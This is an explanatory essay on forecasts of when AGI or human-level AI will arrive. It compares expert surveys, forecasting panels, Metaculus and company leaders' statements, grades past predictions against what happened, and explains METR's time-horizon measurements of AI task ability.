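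AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, compared with 2050 in 2023. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, found by AI, in the same month that the survey came out.

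For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey falls in the same decade, although its milestone was much harder to reach. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected a harder milestone in less time than respondents had ten years earlier.

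### From three answers to one date

Each researcher in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year such as 2047. Half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each.

AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, showing that person's chance of HLMI by every future year. It used gamma curves, a standard family whose shape depends on two numbers. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but often misses the third, so the fitting program chose the one with the smallest total squared error. If F₁(t) is the first researcher's chance of HLMI by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on for N researchers, the pooled forecast is

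F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N.

The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%. It can be far from the date a typical respondent would give.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much these choices matter. Some individual fits were very poor. For one respondent who thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But using curves that passed exactly through all three points barely changed the pooled forecast.

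Taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean has a larger effect. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 80%. The mean is about 18% and the median is 2%, because one enthusiast pulls the mean up. For a much later date, they might say 5, 90, 99, 100 and 100%. The mean is then 79% and the median 99%, because one doubter pulls the mean down. The mean therefore gives higher chances of both early and very late arrival than the median does.

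| Question | Method of pooling | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, weighted equally | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, which gives 2110 for occupations where Grace and colleagues got 2116. The average doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority thought full automation might take many centuries or never happen, and their curves stay near zero.

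The last row is his preferred summary. Its median year of 2073 is much later than 2047 mainly because he combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations. For either question alone, his method gives nearly the same median year as the original method. He had very low confidence that taking medians was an improvement, but he wanted a single headline figure because people were quoting the survey selectively. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks. A combined figure prevents this, but 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't easily both be right.

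### Tasks and occupations

Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two questions should have nearly the same answer. The problem is easiest to see before any curve-fitting, in the median answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed periods:

| Question | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Longest period asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
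| Machines can do every occupation | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The survey assigned people to the questions at random, and both groups were large, so a difference in who answered is very unlikely to explain the gap between their answers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to disregard adoption and estimated when employers would replace all workers.

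Answers to the task question also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. People asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Curves fitted to the two sets of answers put the 50% date 17 and 34 years away, at about 2040 and 2057 respectively. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 combines estimates that are 17 years apart.

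The survey has other inconsistencies. The pooled date for solving long-standing mathematical problems was 2050, three years after the pooled date for machines doing every task better than people. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, notes that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. The median chance that machines could do every task by then, including the tasks of AI researchers, was 30%. When AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

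Respondents' estimates of when AI will match humans moved by decades when the question changed from tasks to occupations, probably because many had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot. Only about a tenth said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. They also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. When asked how much their view on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who gave a year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

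Changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts repeats its wording. Even the half of the 2023 sample who saw the version of the question that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample, so researchers did come to expect it sooner. But 2047 and 2116 are both answers from the same survey, so neither date alone is the expert view.

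### Doubts about current methods

Skeptics often cite a different survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result is evidence about methods rather than timing. A researcher who expects a new technique to produce AGI in 2032 would be among the 76%, and so would one who expects AGI in 2150. The result counts against forecasts that simply extend the growth in computing power, but has less bearing on forecasts that allow for new ideas. It also leaves unclear how much a system can change and still count as a current approach. Companies have changed their training methods considerably since early 2025, for instance by relying much more on practice at tasks with checkable answers.

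In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers also judged what had driven AI progress over the previous decade. They thought progress would have suffered most if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far, and least if researchers had put in half the effort or made half as much progress on algorithms. The two surveys are compatible, since an approach can account for most past progress and still be insufficient to reach AGI.

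### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. The institute asked the panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

The forecasts concern an AI system that outperforms top professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the median expert put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

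The widely quoted 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. To include it, multiply each of the later probabilities by 0.8:

| Year | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the overall chance rises steadily between the last two rows, 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The same correction would also make the superforecasters' date later than 2047.

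These figures are still much higher than Davidson's prior, which gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100 without considering what AI can do. Going from that 20% to the median panelist's 80% raises the odds 16-fold, from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favor. The median panelist is in effect treating everything learned about AI as 16 times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it doesn't. A little of the gap comes from Davidson's stricter cost limit. A skeptic who cites the panel's 2050 against earlier forecasts should also accept its 20% chance by 2039.

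The institute asked panelists to forecast a future vote because there is no agreed test for AGI. This probably makes their dates later. After an AI company releases a system that meets the definition, panelists might argue for years about whether it beats the best tax accountants, actuaries and editors on nine tasks in ten. An impressive product could also persuade a majority too early, but that seems less likely with so strict a definition.

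An earlier LEAP question shows how easily this kind of wording can be misread. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the panel's first report, described this as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur, and the institute had originally made the same mistake, which it corrected after readers objected. Someone who is nearly certain that the rapid scenario will lose might still expect 23% of panelists to choose it, just as a forecaster can expect a party to get 40% of the vote and have almost no chance of winning. For the AGI question, panelists do estimate a probability, though of agreement and not directly of AGI.

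The panel's views have changed only slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. Their answers were steadier than the AI Impacts dates, perhaps because these panelists think about AI forecasts every month. But the question was worded the same way both times, so the results don't show how much the wording matters.

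### Metaculus and other forecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. According to 80,000 Hours, its users in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away, but both of the 2026 dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

For this question, a single system must pass four tests. It must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The model car makes this definition harder to meet than the panel's, because robots lag behind AI that works on a screen. The definition is easier to meet in other respects, because none of the tests takes weeks. A system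 might pass all four and still be unable to close a company's books without help.

Two other groups have forecast AGI under the Metaculus definition. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the median answer among 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 28% chance by 2030. Both groups had shown they could forecast well, but they gave similar probabilities for dates about 18 years apart. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, though Samotsvety's members had also studied AI far more closely.

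### What company leaders say

The heads of the main AI companies give the earliest dates, usually in interviews. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 all three had predicted AGI within five years. Sarma and colleagues describe leaders' forecasts in early 2026 as ranging from one to four years.

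These statements rarely include probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a leader means a median, a most likely year or the earliest plausible one. They also seldom include a test for whether the forecast has come true. In September 2026, when Altman and Jensen Huang called a new model the start of the age of AGI, Altman was in effect judging his own forecast by a standard he could choose afterward, which LEAP panelists can't do.

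### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Who | When asked | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups of experts | 2012–2013 | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 2116 |
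| Metaculus users | February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times their cost | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | January 2025 | "AGI" or something similar, rarely defined | No median; dates from 2026 to 2030 |

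The largest gap in the table, between 2047 and 2116, is between two versions of one survey. Without the 2116 figure, the dates range from the late 2020s to the 2050s, and differences in definition explain much less of that range.

If differences between the milestones explained the gap in dates, the harder milestones would have later dates. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects. It covers physical work as well as desk work, includes every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an earlier date than the LEAP panel gave AGI when asked two and a half years later, after a period of fast progress. The panel's need for a majority vote and the averaging of the researchers' curves may each explain some of this. Still, the panelists appear to be more cautious than the researchers about AI itself. LEAP's superforecasters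 are probably also more cautious than Metaculus users, who expected a robot to assemble a model car 14 years before the superforecasters expected agreement about desk work.

Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions account for only part of the disagreement. They point out that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. One likely reason is that they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 53% of researchers gave at least about even odds to the argument that such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, while 23% gave it no more than a 20% chance. Forecasters who expect the loop to start soon give very early dates. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect a superhuman AI researcher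 in 2027.

### Incentives and selection

AI company leaders benefit from predicting early dates for AGI, which helps them raise money and hire staff, and people who doubted AGI was possible would seldom have founded these companies. They also see models before release, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic about the past 18 months. Their dates deserve some weight, but their incentives were just as strong in years when they had less to show, so we can learn little from their confidence alone.

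Published researchers have less to gain from any particular answer, but 85% of those invited did not reply, which could bias the results. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about its risks would have no special reason to take part, and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts did find that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, which would make the published date slightly too late.

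Respondents' limited knowledge is a bigger problem for these surveys than selection bias. A researcher can publish good papers on one kind of algorithm without following the whole field, and that work doesn't train them to estimate probabilities decades ahead. Grace, who has led the surveys, thinks the answers are worth having as informed guesses but sees little reason to consider them highly reliable.

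Superforecasters have shown skill at estimating probabilities, but mostly for elections, wars and economic figures a year or so away, where past cases are plentiful. They may assume that the world changes slowly because that assumption usually works for such questions. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than most people, and perhaps more impressed by it. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces that problem by asking every panelist the same questions, though its staff choose the experts. A panel with more economists, for example, might give more weight to how slowly earlier technologies spread.

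## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047, but people have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Others have predicted test scores and company revenue a year or two ahead, and we can now compare those predictions with what happened.

The record of past AGI forecasts is biased because, until someone builds AGI, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. This would be true even if most forecasters had predicted dates that were too late. Forecasts of smaller milestones can miss in either direction, so they are better evidence of which way people tend to err.

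### AGI dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known failed forecast. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, traces it to 1960. Either way, the deadline passed in the 1980s. Simon still expected people to have work, because he thought they would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual jobs, some problem solving and services that people want face to face.

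Other pioneers were as optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be solving the hardest problems in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article has many other errors.

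Prominent scientists disagreed with them at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. More than half therefore expected it too early, but the 42% may still turn out to be right. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and that the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

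Past forecasts only partly fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke on a collection of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave AI a 50% chance. About 36% of the dates were 16 to 25 years ahead when the forecaster gave them. The data gave less support to another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

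Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same answers, which suggested that expertise was useless for this question. That finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the groups again:

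| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who work on AGI clearly give earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because they know more about it, or because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. The table can't show which group is more accurate.

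Armstrong and Sotala also doubt experts for a reason independent of the spreadsheet. Experts become good at judgments they make repeatedly and whose results they see quickly. An accountant who estimates a client's tax bill learns within months how close the estimate was. Someone who predicts AGI usually makes a few predictions in a career and may never learn whether they were right.

Three more forecasts, all by company leaders, failed in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. By September 2026 the site had graded five forecasts, including Hinton's about radiologists, and counted only one as correct, the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at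 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site chooses the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, so one in five is not a fair measure of how well company leaders forecast.

The grade a vague forecast gets also depends heavily on who is judging. The scenario *AI 2027* described the AIs of 2025 as working more like employees, taking instructions and making large code changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, judged that description fairly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's very similar forecast as a miss. Todd is also more lenient with company leaders, and thinks that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

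### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He included some of his own, which he had registered after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
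| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

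Todd had predicted higher scores on both tests than most of the panel, so the typical panelist missed by even more. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. This conclusion suits his views, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he and the other panelists had recorded their forecasts in advance, and he also reports that he may have been too optimistic in expecting the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

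He gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12% after two more years. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will be 64%. No score can double forever, but a forecaster who expects a fixed gain in points will make predictions that are far too low for the middle of the climb.

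Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

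The 28-year gap between 2054 and 2026 may make the researchers' forecast look worse than it was. Someone who gives even odds by 2054 might still allow a 5 or 10% chance of success within two years, and events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. The misses on FrontierMath and on open problems both followed from AI becoming good at mathematics sooner than expected, so they are closer to one large error than to several independent ones.

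Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover a wider range of abilities. In each of five areas, she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her mid-August assessment. AI had already solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably met her harder mathematical target, a paper fit for a leading journal, although some people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She thought progress overall was 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

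AI was much less advanced at practical organizing. Cotra could not tell whether it could arrange a birthday party for about 20 guests, one of her easier tasks, and she was sure it could not plan a wedding for 100. Much of an accountant's month resembles planning the wedding, because it involves chasing people for documents and dealing with whatever they send. Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also made them easier for AI. So the faster-than-expected progress she found may overstate how quickly AI is learning ordinary work.

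Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by about six years later, and judged them "just right" overall. An analyst for Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

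### People who expected fast progress

Another group predicted AI test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which explains AI trends. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than most AI researchers did.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
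|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
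| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. Months later, Todd gave a lower figure for a date a year further away, and most LEAP panelists gave even lower ones. So the 2025 results surprised some forecasters but not others, and one panel's recent miss doesn't show that everyone tends to underestimate AI.

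Even these optimists underestimated revenue by nearly half, only partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling it, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have given about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better overall, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. People who expected AGI early tended to predict higher test scores, but some people expect it late because they think test scores are a poor measure of progress toward it, and they may still expect scores to rise quickly. The comparison also included very few skeptics. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group would count as optimists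 in a survey of AI researchers.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is one of the few scenarios with early AGI dates and enough numbers to check along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared actual progress with each of its numerical predictions, and in February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Scores for fixing software faults had risen much more slowly than expected, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

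Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% average by grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Some of the increase from their earlier figure of 65% reflects newer data, but they had also changed which predictions they graded. The update leaves out some older ones, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slower than predicted. They also admit that the scenario was clearly wrong about China, whose government had not merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026 as described. Because they graded their own work and chose which predictions to count, the small increase deserves less weight than the broad result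 that the world has moved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* but far faster than most forecasters expected.

### Fast tests and a steady economy

Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion in AI revenue is less than 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. The companies' sales could double again and still be hard to see in economic statistics.

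AI test scores can also rise a long way before firms change how they work or how many people they employ. People who predicted small effects have so far been right, though some correctly expected slow adoption while others wrongly expected AI to stop improving.

The steady economy is only weak evidence for the skeptics, however, because people who expected rapid AI progress mostly predicted it too. The test scores are more informative because the two sides disagreed about them in advance. On this evidence, assuming slow change has recently been a poor way to predict what AI can do, but a good way to predict its effect on the economy as a whole.

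### From 18 months to an AGI date

A forecaster whose predictions have been too slow for 18 months should probably bring their AGI date forward. Suppose someone in 2025 expected AGI in 2050, but progress was then one and a half times as fast as they had assumed. If it stayed that fast, AGI would take about 17 years instead of 25 and arrive around 2042. A similar correction makes the dates in *AI 2027* later. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development predicted to take two years would take two years and eight months. The two corrected forecasts are closer together but still more than a decade apart.

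The correction also assumes that the remaining work resembles what AI companies have done so far. According to Armstrong and Sotala, people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but badly when it needs a new insight. Rising test scores show that the steady work is producing results. If AGI also needs a way for AI to keep learning on the job, as a new accountant does, and nobody knows how to build that, then 18 months of good scores don't help much in predicting when someone will find it.

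In the August update, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland reached different forecasts even though they had graded the same past predictions and used the same computer model. They were forecasting the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates, assuming that only technical limits slow the work, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Much of the disagreement was about the model's inputs and what the model leaves out, such as whether a shortage of good training data will slow progress.

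Short-term forecasts are still useful for testing the reasoning behind a long-term one. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 because AI can't do original mathematics has now lost that reason. If their reason is instead that AI can't manage a long project with many people, it still stands, and Cotra's wedding example is a fair test of whether they should change their mind.

### Rutherford and Wright

People who expect AGI soon often point to experts who thought a breakthrough was far away just before it happened. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Soon afterward the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1942 he helped build the first reactor. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before their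 first powered flight, that people would not fly for fifty years.

Both men knew their subjects. Rutherford knew that firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because most of the particles missed. He was right about that method, but nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms could split and release the neutrons needed to split others. Wright had just spent a discouraging summer testing gliders. An expert can know why current methods fail without knowing how soon someone will find a better one. So an AI researcher's view that AGI is fifty years away does not rule out its arrival in five.

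These stories are weak evidence that AGI is close, because people remember them for their endings and rarely repeat the story of an expert who said something was decades away and was right. Simon's forecast is an equally good story about the opposite mistake, and Shannon, who thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, has so far been correct. To learn how often experts miss a breakthrough that is close, researchers would have to collect forecasts before the results were known and count the misses in both directions. The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is a small example. The 42% who expected to wait more than fifty years are the only respondents not yet proved wrong.

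## Extrapolating from test results

Forecasters can also measure AI's performance, work out how fast it is improving, and calculate when it would reach a chosen level. This method relies on AI's own record rather than on precedents from earlier technologies, so a skeptic can't refute it by saying that machines have never done all mental work. The skeptic has to dispute the measurements, the assumption that the trend will last, or the choice of level.

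### Computing power and the human brain

Few measurements of AI's general ability existed in 2020, so Ajeya Cotra extrapolated computing power instead. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, she estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

She used biology to guess how much computation the training would take. Her lowest estimate started from the computation one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and her highest from that of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. The two differ by a factor of more than a trillion, so she spread her probability over them and several estimates in between. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms, and the amount a company would spend on training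 one system. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a brain's computation is weak evidence of how much a machine of a different design would need. Cotra had also assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Better data can correct a trend like that one, but an estimate of what human-level AI would require is harder to correct, and forecasts based on newer measurements have the same difficulty.

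### Tasks timed on people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what AI can do in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The original 170 took people between about a second and 16 hours.
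2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. An AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100%, to show how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. These are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons.

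If the 50% horizon is H hours, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^k must equal 1/4. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put 80% horizons at about a fifth of 50% horizons, which makes k about 0.86. On the same curve, tasks with a 99% chance of success would be some 200 times shorter than H. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then be that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

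A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not the AI, which is usually several times faster at the tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so letting it try again helps only with that last group.

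METR also counts only tasks that are hard to split up. Preparing a thousand one-hour tax returns is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Finding out why a company's accounts don't balance can be a single long task if each correction reveals another error.

### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the organization increased the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models, including these:

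| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

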